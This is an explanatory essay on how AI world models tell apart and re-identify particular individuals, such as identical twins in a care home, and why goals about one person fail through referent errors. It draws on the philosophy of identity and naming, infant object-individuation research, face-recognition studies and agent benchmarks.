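# How AI world models track persisting individuals, and why goals depend on it

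## Goals about one particular person or thing

Many goals concern one particular person or thing, such as a specific patient, a specific ring, or the user who gave an instruction. An AI system can pursue such a goal only if it can tell that individual from similar ones and recognise it again later. People do this all day without much thought. Hospitals use wristbands, photographs and barcodes to help, and philosophers have argued since antiquity about what it means to be the same thing. This matters to people who build or study AI systems because a system may have exactly the goal its designers intended and still serve the wrong person.

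Suppose the staff of a care home tell a robot assistant to look after Ana, whose identical twin, Bea, also lives there. The assistant can largely follow the instruction "Keep the residents healthy" without knowing who is who. If it treats a woman with a fever, it has helped the twin who was ill even if it has mistaken her for her sister. But if it is told "Give Ana her medicine" and gives the pills to Bea, it has failed, even though its cameras may have recorded exactly what they would have recorded had it succeeded.

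Care depends on a person's history, so the general goal can also require re-identification, which means recognising that an individual met now is one met before. For example, an assistant that gives a woman a painkiller at noon and meets her again at one o'clock should know that she is the same woman. But the general goal does not require knowing which of the two women is Ana.

### The basic terms

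A *world model* is the part of a system that represents its surroundings and predicts what will happen in them. The standard formal version, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also uses, has two components. A transition model gives the probability of each next state of the world, given the present state and the agent's action. An observation model gives the probability of what the agent will see in each state, and is needed because agents rarely see everything. A *latent variable* is a quantity that the agent does not observe and has to infer from things it does observe. For example, the assistant has to infer which twin is sitting in the armchair from her face, her cardigan or the door she came through.

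The model's *ontology* is the set of things, kinds and variables it uses to describe the world. The model can represent "Ana is in the armchair" if its ontology has an entry for each resident, but not if it has only rooms, faces and body temperatures. A later revision may add or remove the entry for Ana.

A *utility function* assigns each possible state or history of the world a number for how good it is. We can use one to state the difference between the two instructions more precisely. For any state $w$ of the home, let $\sigma(w)$ be the state in which Ana and Bea have traded places completely, including their rooms, ailments and pills taken. If utility is the sum of all the residents' health, the trade never changes it, so $U(\sigma(w)) = U(w)$ for every $w$. If utility is 1 when Ana has taken her medicine and 0 otherwise, the trade changes it whenever exactly one of the twins has taken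 her medicine. The first function concerns a kind of thing, residents, while the second concerns an *individual*, one particular person or thing that exists over time. The individual a goal is about is the goal's *referent*, whether the goal picks her out by a name, a description or some other link. A *referent error* is a belief, goal or action that concerns a different individual from the one intended.

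### Being alike and being the same one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* distinguishes two relations that English calls "the same". Things are qualitatively identical to the extent that they share properties, so two poodles are more qualitatively identical than a poodle and a Great Dane. Numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself. Ana and Bea are about as alike as two people get, but they are not numerically identical.

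Likeness is poor evidence of identity, because two distinct things can match and one thing can change while remaining itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another. Williamson's *Identity* (1998) traces misjudgements about identity to the fact that one thing can appear in many guises. On the day the hairdresser visits, Bea may look more like yesterday's Ana than Ana does.

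A firmer rule is Leibniz's law: if x is y, then everything true of x is true of y. So if the woman in the armchair is allergic to penicillin and Ana is not, the assistant can infer that the woman is not Ana. But this inference works only with properties that the model represents. The philosopher W. V. Quine considered a language about people that lacks the vocabulary to distinguish any two with the same income. Inside that language, "has the same income as" obeys every rule that identity obeys. Quine suggested reinterpreting the language as one about income groups, which leaves the truth conditions of every sentence unchanged.

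This also describes a possible defect in the assistant, with faces in place of incomes. A world model that describes residents only by their faces would treat "has the same face as" as identity, and no check inside the model would reveal a mistake. On Quine's reading there may even be no mistake, because the model is an accurate model of faces and has no entry for Ana.

Face recognition software often fails to tell identical twins apart. In *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested current face matchers on 21,120 pairs of photographs from 80 sets of celebrity twins. Half the pairs showed one person twice and half showed both twins. The matchers classified just over 76% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. More than half the sets had a mole, freckle or other skin mark that distinguished the twins, but the matchers made no use of it. In a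 2022 evaluation described in the same paper, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matched only one in 10,000 pairs of people who were not twins. At that threshold, most algorithms accepted one identical twin as the other 98 or 99% of the time, and the best did so about half the time. In an earlier experiment, 25 people did better, averaging 93% with unlimited time and sharp, posed photographs. They cited skin marks most often on the pairs they got right.

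### From a wrong representation to a wrong action

The claim to examine is that when a goal names an individual, the system has access to her only through its model, so an error in its internal representation of her redirects its action, even if whoever set the goal stated it correctly. Suppose the assistant's entry for Ana now tracks Bea as she moves around the building. If told "Give Ana her medicine," the assistant will take the pills to Bea. More careful wording won't help if the assistant still uses that entry to find Ana.

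In the following medical cases, none of which involved AI, everyone had the right goal but applied it to the wrong person or thing. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, describe a man who lost a healthy kidney. He had the same name as the patient due for the operation. In another case, a team let a patient in cardiac arrest die because a member of staff had opened someone else's record by mistake during the emergency, and the team followed the do-not-resuscitate order in it. *Embryo mix-up due to erroneous identification* covers five transfers of the wrong embryo at five German fertility clinics between 2022 and 2024. In one of them, the staff had identified the patient correctly and prepared the right embryo, but embryos for several patients were ready at once. Someone handed the gynaecologist another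 patient's embryo, and nobody compared the labels at that point.

Software agents make the same sort of mistake. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) calls it an entity binding failure when an agent picks the correct tool but applies it to the wrong person, file, account or record. An agent that emails the wrong Maria has chosen the right function and made a valid call, so it will pass a test that scores only those two things.

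Referent errors would be only a nuisance if nearly all important goals were general. Some large goals do tolerate mix-ups, as when a campaign to vaccinate a town confuses a few residents and still protects the town. But carrying out a general goal usually means pursuing particular ones. Keeping residents healthy involves giving a particular woman a particular drug, and the kidney operation was presumably part of someone's general aim of treating the sick. Referent errors matter more when a single one is irreversible than when they are small and average out.

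If Ana wears a barcode, the assistant may not need a subtle model of who she is, but it still has to know whether the barcode is on the right woman. This is usually easier than working out who she is, but it still requires keeping track of an individual. There is good evidence that labels help. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis in which hospitals with electronic identification put the wrong patient's blood in a tube less than a third as often as those that relied on manual checks. They also report that staff defeat the system by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bedside, so the scan doesn't check that they have the right patient.

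The assistant could also ask the user, but until recently language models seldom did. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, questions with several possible meanings, including names that several people share. Most of the models recognized 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but they nearly always answered when just given the question. Even the model that asked most often requested clarification only about 5% of the time. Newer systems ask more often, though still not often. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of the information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total,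 of which only 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

It matters when an agent refuses or asks, as well as how often. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one in which the agent should act and one in which it should refuse or ask. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents took an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight, before noticing the reason to stop.

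These figures cover many kinds of missing or conflicting information, of which confusion about identity is only a small part, and they will probably improve. A harder problem is that an assistant has to be in doubt before it asks. If it is confident that the woman in front of it is Ana, it has no reason to ask, and if its ontology has a single entry for both twins, it cannot formulate the question. Even after a nurse has said "that's Bea", the assistant still has to keep track of which twin is Bea once both have left the room.

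### What a capable agent's model must contain

All of this assumes that the system has a world model, which not everyone accepts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require internal representations. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that a broad class of agents must have a world model.

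Their environment consists of a finite set of states and at least two actions. Each transition probability $p$ is the chance that a given action $a$ in a given state $s$ leads to a given state $s'$. These probabilities never change, some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the agent sees the current state in full. A goal is a set of states, or of states paired with actions, that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also form sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, and alternatives joined by "or". An agent qualifies if, on all such goals, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. The theorem is that, for $n$ greater than 1, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate $\hat p$ of every transition probability $p$, with

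$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}\;p(1-p)}.$$

The proof estimates the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ by having the agent choose between two incompatible goals. The agent will try $a$ in $s$ a fixed number of times, and must commit beforehand either to reaching $s'$ at most $r$ times or to reaching it more than $r$ times. A good agent commits to the more likely outcome. As $r$ increases, the agent eventually switches from "more" to "at most", and the value of $r$ at which it switches shows roughly how often it reaches $s'$, and therefore the probability. The result does not apply to agents that care only about the very next step. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal without knowing any of these probabilities.

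The theorem takes the set of states as given. If "Ana in the armchair, Bea in bed" and its reverse are separate states, an agent that sees the full state already sees which twin is which. If the two arrangements are grouped into one state, the theorem doesn't require the agent's model to distinguish them. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent that sees only part of the state would have to learn about latent variables, such as the twins' identities in the care home.

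In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random. The extension is of limited help because the goals are still about true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random, with no penalty for delay, until the goal eventually comes about. By that standard, an assistant would succeed if it wandered the corridors handing out pills until some reached Ana. Cifuentes points out that if the goals are instead about what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world at all.

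A result by Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, bears more directly on keeping people apart. It concerns an agent's memory, and it tests the agent with bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Say a woman with the twins' face is in the armchair. In one history she came out of Ana's room and in another out of Bea's, and the assistant's present view is identical. The bet is that a scan of her wristband will read "Ana", which is 90% likely after the first history and 10% likely after the second. An assistant that remembers the difference wins 90% of the time. One whose memory treats the two histories alike has to bet the same way after both, and across the two it wins 50% of the time, which is 44% below the best attainable. Nayebi's general bound puts the average shortfall at no less than

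$$q\,\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the least distance of the two probabilities from one half (0.4 here) and $q$ is how often the evaluation produces a pair of histories that the memory confuses together with a bet that separates them.

If none of the bets depends on which twin is which, both $q$ and the bound are zero. Nayebi says explicitly that no theorem can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test. The agent must also be able to observe some difference between the twins, even if it is only a wristband. An assistant whose training goals never depended on telling Ana from Bea could therefore excel at all of them and still have no way to carry out an instruction that concerned only one of the sisters.

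## How people tell objects apart and follow them over time

Psychologists distinguish re-identification from *individuation*, which means deciding how many individuals there are and where one ends and another begins. If a nurse sees a woman in the lounge and, a minute later, a woman in the corridor, the nurse has to decide whether that was one woman or two. The tasks overlap, since deciding that there was only one woman also means re-identifying her. But a nurse who sees Ana and Bea side by side knows that there are two women and may not know which one was at breakfast.

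Telling objects apart and following them over time both depend on what kind of thing they are. Xu and Carey (1996) point out in *Infants' Metaphysics* that nobody can count what is in a pack of cards without knowing whether to count cards, suits or molecules. A caterpillar that turns into a butterfly is still the same animal but not the same caterpillar. Philosophers call a concept such as "card" or "animal" a *sortal* when it determines how to count things and when to call them the same. The most general sortal that Xu and Carey consider is "physical object", meaning a bounded thing that moves along a continuous path. More specific sortals can take precedence over it. When a crusher flattens a car, an onlooker can follow the metal continuously, yet most people would say that the car no longer exists.

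### Object files and visual indexes

In 1992 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system opens an *object file* on each thing a person attends to. *Perceived Object Continuity and Spontaneous Retrieval of Features from an Inhibited Object* describes the file as a temporary record of the object's features, such as its shape and colour. It also records the object's location. When something appears nearby a moment later, the visual system automatically reviews the file. If it seems to be the same object, the system updates the file; otherwise, it opens a new one.

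Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a simpler representation, the *visual index*. It is a mental pointer that attaches to a conspicuous object and stays with it as it moves, without recording what the object is. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, repeat a comparison of visual indexes to the pins a logistician uses to track her company's trucks on a map. Each pin stands for one truck and moves with it, but carries no information about its load. In this comparison, an object file would be a card clipped to the pin.

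There is some evidence that people can keep track of an object even after forgetting what it looks like. Kibbe and Leslie (2019) describe experiments in which six-month-olds watch someone hide two different objects, one after the other, in separate places. The infants remember what the second object looked like, but not the first. Yet they show surprise if the first object has vanished, so they seem to remember that something was there.

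Working memory uses a pointer to link each item to its representation. When this link breaks, working memory discards the representation and starts again, and in the meantime people miss even conspicuous changes. In *Working memory's pointer system is governed by physical objecthood, not spatiotemporal information*, Balaban (2026) asked people to report changes in the shapes of moving items. Balaban concludes that the link depends on whether the item remains an intact physical object. Many theorists have assumed that it depends on position and motion.

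### Tracking several things at once

Pylyshyn and his colleague Ron Storm devised the standard test of how many things a person can follow. Jiang, Matuk and colleagues (2026), in *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A screen shows about 6 to 12 identical objects, such as circles.
2. A few of them flash or change colour, which marks them as targets, and then go back to looking like the rest.
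3. All the circles move around the screen.
4. The experimenter points out one circle, and the participant says whether it was a target.

Since the circles look alike, the participant can only succeed by following the targets. People can usually follow three or four. They can follow fewer when the circles move faster, when targets pass close to other circles, or when the targets are in the same half of the visual field. Researchers disagree about why speed matters. Speed itself may limit tracking, or faster circles may pass close to each other more often, giving people more chances to confuse them.

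The limit drops to one or two when people must also remember which target is which. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an animated chart in which each dot is a country and the labels are out of sight. The limit probably drops because the viewer has to keep linking each identity to a new position, one object at a time. Eye-tracking studies fit this explanation, because people's eyes jump between targets more when identities matter, and more often still when the targets speed up. Tracking positions also competes with tracking identities, since participants told to concentrate on positions tracked positions better and identities worse.

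A nurse watching a garden could therefore keep track of four residents who mustn't wander off, but would struggle to know at every moment which of them was Ana. If the twins crossed paths behind a hedge, she might mistake each for the other, an error called an *identity swap*, and still be right that both were in the garden. *Prediction processes during multiple object tracking (MOT)* summarises Steven Yantis's evidence that people treat the targets as parts of a single virtual object. That would help explain why people can still tell which objects belong to the group after losing track of which is which.

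The experiment doesn't prove that people have visual indexes. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* (2024) presents a model with two maps, one of where the objects are and one of where the person is attending, so a person can attend to a spot the target has already left. In Pylyshyn's theory that can't happen, because attention reaches a place only through the object indexed there. The two-map model fits findings that a target's perceived position lags behind its real one.

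Infants have a similar limit of about three objects, but they fail more completely when they exceed it. *Crossing the Boundary* (2025) reviews experiments in which infants aged 10 to 12 months crawled to one of two containers after watching an adult put crackers into each. They chose the container with more crackers when the choice was one against two or three, but chose at random when it was one against four.

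### When infants infer a second object

Tracking experiments use objects that stay in view or disappear only briefly, whereas Xu and Carey studied what infants conclude when objects go out of sight. They brought toys out from behind a screen, removed the screen to show either one toy or two, and timed how long the infants looked. Infants tend to look longer at things they did not expect. They also tend to look longer at two different toys than at one, so the researchers measured this baseline preference separately. An infant who expected two toys should look longer than usual at one, which would shrink or reverse the preference.

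The first experiment used two screens with a gap between them. A toy came out at the far left and went back, then an identical toy came out at the far right and went back. Nothing crossed the gap, so a single toy could not have made both appearances. The 10-month-olds looked longer when removing the screens revealed only one toy, which suggests that they, like adults, expected two.

The next experiment used a single wide screen. A toy duck came out on one side and went back, then a foam ball came out on the other side and went back. One group of infants saw the toys only in turn. Another group first saw both at once, one on each side of the screen. A later experiment compared 10-month-olds with 12-month-olds, using familiar things (a ball, a bottle, a cup and a book) that appeared only in turn. The mean looking times, in seconds, were:

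| What the infants saw | Age in months | Baseline: one object / two | After the events: one object / two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two screens, nothing crosses the gap | 10 | 3.8 / 4.7 | 9.3 / 7.5 |
| One screen, toys first shown together | 10 | 8.3 / 11.7 | 6.7 / 6.8 |
| One screen, toys only in turn | 10 | 8.3 / 11.7 | 7.3 / 10.3 |
| One screen, familiar things only in turn | 10 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 6.9 / 10.7 |
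| One screen, familiar things only in turn | 12 | 8.1 / 11.5 | 8.7 / 7.7 |

The 10-month-olds who had seen the toys only one at a time looked at the outcomes much as if they had seen no events. They could apparently tell the toys apart without concluding that there were two. In another experiment, infants soon looked less when the same kind of toy kept appearing, but not when a duck and a ball alternated. Xu and Carey compare the infants to someone who passes a leaf on the way to class and a leaf in the same place on the way back, and leaves open whether it was the same leaf. The researchers could not rule out the possibility that the infants thought there was one object that was sometimes yellow and duck-shaped and sometimes white and round.

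These groups were small, with 12 to 16 infants in each, but the finding has held up fairly well. Xu and colleagues (2004) list four further studies that found the failure at 9 or 10 months and one by another group that reproduced the change by 12 months. The result also holds when researchers measure reaching instead of looking time. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy*, took two toys out of a box and put them back, then secretly removed one and let the infant reach in. An infant who believed there were two toys should keep searching after finding one. Both ten-month-olds and one-year-olds did so if they had seen the toys together. When the toys had appeared only one at a time, 12 of 16 one-year-olds reached more often than they did after seeing a single toy, compared with 4 of 16 ten-month-olds. Xu, Carey and Welch (1999), in *Infants' ability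 to use object kind information for object individuation*, found the same change with a duck sitting on a toy car. Ten-month-olds treated the pair as two objects only after seeing the duck move separately.

In the most direct challenge, *Object individuation in infancy*, Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) showed infants as young as four and a half months a ball that went behind a screen and a box that came out on the other side. The infants looked longer when the screen was too narrow to hide both, and Wilcox and Baillargeon inferred that the infants had counted two objects. Van de Walle and colleagues reply that the infants may have seen one object change its appearance, as adults often do with such displays. FORRT's replication record, *Object Individuation in Infancy*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2013, which had a mixed outcome and found no sign that the infants used the difference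 between the objects.

### Competing explanations

Xu and Carey's explanation is that infants start with the general sortal "physical object" and acquire sortals like "duck" and "ball" towards their first birthday. These let them reason that a duck does not turn into a ball. Language may help. In the original experiments, 10-month-olds did better if their parents thought they understood two or three of the words for the objects, rather than one or none. That comparison involved only 23 infants and could not show which ability came first. Better evidence comes from a later experiment in which 9-month-olds succeeded if someone named each toy as it appeared.

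But sortals do not explain everything. One-year-olds presumably know what balls are, yet they fail to infer that there are two when a small ball and a large ball of another colour and pattern appear in turn. They can even fail to expect any object at all, which uncertainty about whether there is one object or two would not explain. *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects* (Lin, Stavans and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds saw two red cups with different patterns, one after the other. They were not surprised when the screen came down and there was no cup, but infants who had seen the same cup on both sides were.

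To explain this, Maayan Stavans and colleagues proposed in 2019 that infants use two systems. An object-file system decides how many objects there are from their locations and broad categories. A physical-reasoning system predicts what will happen in an event, such as one thing passing behind another, and also uses features that the infant has learned are relevant to that sort of event. When the event ends, the systems must agree on the number of objects, or the infant stores no usable memory of the event and expects nothing in particular. Hildebrandt and colleagues set out the model's predictions for the main kinds of experiment:

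| What the infant sees | Hidden objects: object-file system | Hidden objects: physical-reasoning system | What the infant expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, repeatedly | 1 | 1 | One |
| Two objects in different places at once | 2 | 2 | Two |
| Two objects of different categories, in turn | 2 | 2 | Two |
| Two objects of one category, in turn | 1 | 2 | Nothing in particular |
| The same, but a transparent panel remains when the screen drops | 1 | 2 | Two |
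| The same, but one object stays outside the hiding place | 0 | 1 | One |

With the transparent panel, the objects are still behind something, so the event has not ended and the physical-reasoning system keeps control. When one object stays outside, the systems' representations conflict at first, but the object-file system can add the missing object because the objects are in different locations.

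Lin and colleagues tested a prediction that separates this model from Xu and Carey's. If the object-file system only needs a different label for each object, even a temporary label should be enough. They tested ninety-six 14-month-olds with two cylinders that differed only in colour and pattern. When infants had first seen one cylinder resting on a base and the other holding the base up, they later expected two cylinders behind the screen. These roles are temporary and don't make the cylinders different kinds of object. In a second experiment, after seeing rows of similarly shaped things, 9-month-olds succeeded with a pair of objects that they would normally fail to count. These results are good evidence that infants don't need stable kinds to tell objects apart, although the research group includes Stavans, and a test by others would be more persuasive.

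Hildebrandt and colleagues doubt that infants represent individual objects at all. They point out that the physical-reasoning system alone predicts the right answer in five of the six cases, and that both it and the object-file system are wrong in the sixth. They suggest that infants learn which patterns of features usually follow others. Two ducks make a different pattern from one, and two screens have different edges from one, so an infant could expect the right scene without counting. A video camera records enough to distinguish these scenes, though it has no concept of an object. They also cite neural networks that predict the next frame of a video without representing individual objects.

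This is a fair warning against reading too much into a long look. But the two-system model was built to explain the sixth case, and its prediction there comes from the disagreement between the systems, so scoring each system separately leaves that prediction out. To explain the same case, Hildebrandt and colleagues must also assume that infants have not yet learned what follows when one pattern replaces another. Their account also has difficulty explaining the six-month-olds who forget what a hidden object looked like but still expect it to exist. They could reply that the infants keep some vaguer pattern. Any visible difference in number is also a difference in features, so it is hard to think of a looking experiment that would refute their account.

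### Short gaps and long gaps

The infants in the screen experiments relied on position and motion before they relied on appearance. Adults often do the same over very short intervals. Xu and Carey cite displays in which shapes vanish and others appear elsewhere a fraction of a second later. People see a red square turn into a green circle if that means less movement overall, even when another red square has appeared further away. Fields (2014), in *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency*, reports the same pattern when something hides an object for a few hundred milliseconds. An object can't move far in that time, so its position is a good guide to its identity.

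People sometimes rely on surface features instead of motion, however. *Prediction processes during multiple object tracking (MOT)* notes that people use either one to find an object again after it briefly disappears, depending on which is available and reliable. *The role of color in transsaccadic object correspondence* (2023) concludes that a drastic change in an important feature during an eye movement can make people treat the object as a new one.

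Once a gap lasts more than a few seconds, there may be no path left to follow. An infant who wakes up to find a toy in another place has to recognise it by its features. Fields describes a simple rule, which is to assume that something that looks just like a thing seen earlier is that thing and may have moved. The rule would be useless with Ana and Bea. It also has to allow for change, and which changes it should allow depends on the kind of thing. In Xu and Carey's example, a larger plant may be the same plant after it has grown, but a larger chair is a different chair.

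People also consider what could have happened in between. Four- and five-year-olds can use an object's history to distinguish it from an exact duplicate, and by four they consider that history when judging the object's worth. But usually nobody saw what happened, and Fields argues that people then make up a history, such as "someone put it there". Brain-imaging studies suggest that areas involved in planning actions contribute to this. Fields offers the idea as a model to test. It implies that a person who invents a plausible enough history can accept the wrong object as the right one.

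### How infants tell people apart

According to Pickron and Cheries's *Infants' Individuation of Faces by Gender* (2019), newborns can tell their mother's face from that of a similar-looking woman. This doesn't show that they think of her as one particular person who goes away and comes back. Xu and Carey make the same point about infants who react differently to their mothers and fathers. They also mention preliminary evidence that very young infants keep track of people by place and movement rather than by looks.

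Infants use the difference between human and non-human to tell objects apart earlier than they use the difference between a duck and a ball. In the single-screen experiment, 10-month-olds who see a doll and a toy dog in turn expect two objects. Pickron and Cheries used the box-search method with photographs of real faces mounted on blocks. Infants of 12 and 24 months searched as though the box held two things when they had seen a human face and a face-shaped picture with geometric shapes in place of features. When they had seen a man's face and a woman's face, only the 24-month-olds did, although infants can perceive the difference between male and female faces by three months.

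In the experiment closest to the case of Ana and Bea, Stavans and colleagues showed 10-month-olds two female dolls. The dolls looked much less alike than the twins do. One had light skin, blue eyes and blonde braids, and the other had dark skin, brown eyes and loose brown hair. The infants showed no surprise when the dolls appeared in turn and the screen then dropped to reveal only one, but they did show surprise when there was a transparent panel behind the screen. They had evidently registered that there were two dolls, but without the panel they could not use that knowledge after the screen dropped.

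## Three ways a goal can pick out one individual

Even if an assistant never loses track of either twin, its goal must still specify which one to look after. A nurse who means Ana could describe her as "the resident in room 4". The nurse could instead refer to a past event that links the goal to Ana, as in "the person enrolled on Monday, whoever she now resembles". Or the nurse could identify her from the assistant's viewpoint, as "the person now speaking to me". All three phrases may fit Ana on the day the nurse sets the goal, but a week later they may fit different women.

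### De dicto, de re and de se

Philosophers have Latin names for these kinds of goal. A *de dicto* goal ("about what is said") concerns whoever fits a description, so an assistant with a de dicto goal about the resident in room 4 looks after whoever lives there. A *de re* goal ("about the thing") concerns one particular individual, however that individual is described. If the goal about the person enrolled on Monday is de re, the enrolment only connects the goal to Ana, and from then on the goal is about her. A *de se* goal ("about oneself") picks things out by their relation to the agent that has the goal, for example "the person now speaking to me".

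The wording of an instruction often leaves open which kind of goal it expresses. A nurse who says "Keep an eye on the resident in room 4" may mean Ana and mention the room only to help the assistant find her. But if the heating in room 4 is broken, the nurse may mean whoever is in there.

The difference matters most when the assistant can change who fits the description. Let $h_w(x)$ be the health of person $x$ in state $w$ of the home, and let $r(w)$ be whoever lives in room 4 in that state. The de dicto and de re goals are then

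$$U_{\text{room}}(w) = h_w(r(w)), \qquad U_{\text{Ana}}(w) = h_w(\text{Ana}).$$

Suppose Ana has a fever and Bea is well. If they swap rooms, $U_{\text{room}}$ goes up although nobody's health has changed, so an assistant that maximises $U_{\text{room}}$ has a reason to move Ana out, while one that maximises $U_{\text{Ana}}$ does not. If the twins swap everything, including their ailments, $U_{\text{room}}$ stays the same, as does the total health of the residents. By that test the room goal is a general goal, even though only one woman fits it at a time.

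The utility function for a de se goal has to depend on which robot has the goal and what time it is, as well as on the state of the home, $w$. Two robots that each aim to help the person speaking to them may be helping different women at the same moment, in the same state. A robot could also know the whole state without knowing which robot it is. If a screen in the corridor shows that a resident is trying to speak to robot 7, robot 7 will stop and listen only if it realises that it is robot 7.

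This causes trouble for an assistant that learns its goals by imitating people. Suppose Ana wants her knee to get better. If the assistant copies this goal and keeps the "my" in "my knee", it will look after its own joints. To help Ana, it has to replace "my" with a link to her.

### Rooms, cards and names

Suppose Ana lives in room 4 and Bea lives in room 5. On Monday, a nurse enrolled Ana by photographing her and giving her a login card. The table shows whom each goal serves after each of three separate events, assuming the assistant identifies "the person now speaking to me" anew each time someone speaks.

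| What happens | "The resident in room 4" (de dicto) | "The person enrolled on Monday" (de re) | "The person now speaking to me" (de se) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twins exchange rooms, then Ana speaks to the assistant | Bea | Ana | Ana |
| Bea logs in with Ana's card and speaks to the assistant | Ana | Ana | Bea |
| Ana changes her name, then speaks to the assistant | Ana | Ana | Ana |

The change of name doesn't affect these goals because none of them uses the name. A goal about "the resident called Ana", read as a description, would now be about nobody, or about Bea if she took the name.

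If an assistant with the de re goal trusts the card and takes Ana's pills to Bea, it has made a referent error, which it could discover and correct by, for instance, checking the photograph or asking a nurse. Under the de se goal, helping Bea is not an error, even if the nurse had Ana in mind.

The assistant can affect who lives in room 4 and, to some extent, who speaks to it, but it can't change whom the nurse enrolled on Monday. It could only alter the record. This is an advantage of tying a goal to a past event when the goal concerns one particular person, as with medicine. The other forms suit other jobs, since breakfast for room 4 should go to whoever is staying there, and an answer should go to whoever asked the question.

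### Gödel, Schmidt and the chain of naming

A goal can instead use a name, such as "Ana", but then something has to determine whom the name refers to. For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that descriptions did this. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* sets out John Searle's version, in which the meaning of "Aristotle" is a loose set of descriptions, some of which may count for more than others. One speaker may know that Aristotle taught Alexander, and another only that he was the most famous philosopher from Stagira. Both refer to the man whom the whole set picks out.

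Saul Kripke argued against this view in lectures he gave in 1970. Dayley retells Kripke's best-known case in *By Gödel I Do Not Mean Schmidt*. The only thing many people know about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose an obscure friend of his called Schmidt actually produced the proof. If the description determined whom the name refers to, these people would be talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that they are talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

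A defender of descriptions could reply that a larger set of descriptions can still pick out the right person when one of them is false. But Kripke's other cases involve people who have hardly any correct information about the person they refer to. Someone who believes only that Einstein invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein. Someone who knows only that Cicero was a Roman orator can refer to Cicero, without supposing that Rome had just one famous orator.

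Kripke proposed that a name's history determines which individual it refers to. Someone first gives the name to an individual, such as a baby. Others learn the name from people who were there and pass it on, each referring to whomever the previous speaker referred to. A later speaker can refer to that individual while knowing almost nothing about her and without remembering where he heard the name.

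The Gödel case suggests that facts about a person are a risky way to define whom a goal is about. Suppose a clerk has mixed up the twins' files, so that the file labeled "Ana" has Bea's date of birth, allergies and room number. A goal about whoever fits that file is now about Bea. But if the goal is about the woman the nurse enrolled, it is still about Ana, and the assistant can find and correct the mistakes in her file. Descriptions are still useful evidence for finding her.

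### How a name can move

A name can pass from speaker to speaker in an unbroken chain and still end up referring to the wrong thing. *Causal historical theory of reference* gives the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of "Madagascar". Local people used the name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo meant to use it as they did, but he applied it to the island. Each later speaker picked it up from an earlier one, as Kripke's account requires, and the name now refers to the island.

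Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, accepts that the account must explain how a name's reference can change when the original naming cannot. Devitt's answer is that people tie a name to its bearer both at the naming ceremony and whenever they later use the name in the bearer's presence, and most names acquire many of these ties. On this view, "Madagascar" came to refer to the island because so many sailors and mapmakers used the name while dealing with the island that their uses outweighed the older ones.

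The same could happen in the care home. If Bea uses Ana's card for months, and staff who see the login greet her as Ana, the name "Ana" may come to refer to Bea there. A goal that follows the home's current use of the name would then switch to Bea. A goal tied to Monday's enrolment would stay with Ana, but if the nurse had enrolled Bea by mistake, it would stay with Bea instead.

Repeated contact with the right person can protect against either failure if the checks are independent. A nurse who has known the twins for years provides new evidence when she identifies Ana, but a login with the card provides very little, because Bea borrowed the card. Whoever writes the goal should therefore specify what happens when the enrolment and later identifications disagree, instead of relying on whichever occurs more often.

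### Originals and perfect duplicates

People often care which individual they have even when they can't tell it apart from another. The psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested this with young children in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008). They showed the children a machine that seemed to copy any object. It was actually a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen placed a matching item inside.

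The children were three to six years old. Some brought a toy or blanket they were strongly attached to, usually one they slept with, and others brought a toy they merely liked. According to Women's Health Today's *The comfort of childhood toys and attachment* (2017), four of the strongly attached children refused to have the object copied, and 13 of the 18 who allowed it rejected the duplicate. If these counts are right, 17 of 22 turned down either the copying or the copy. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* says a quarter refused the copying, while Gelman and Echelbarger (2019), in *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion*, say that most did. They add that children without an attachment object tended to choose the duplicate of their toy, perhaps because it was new and exciting.

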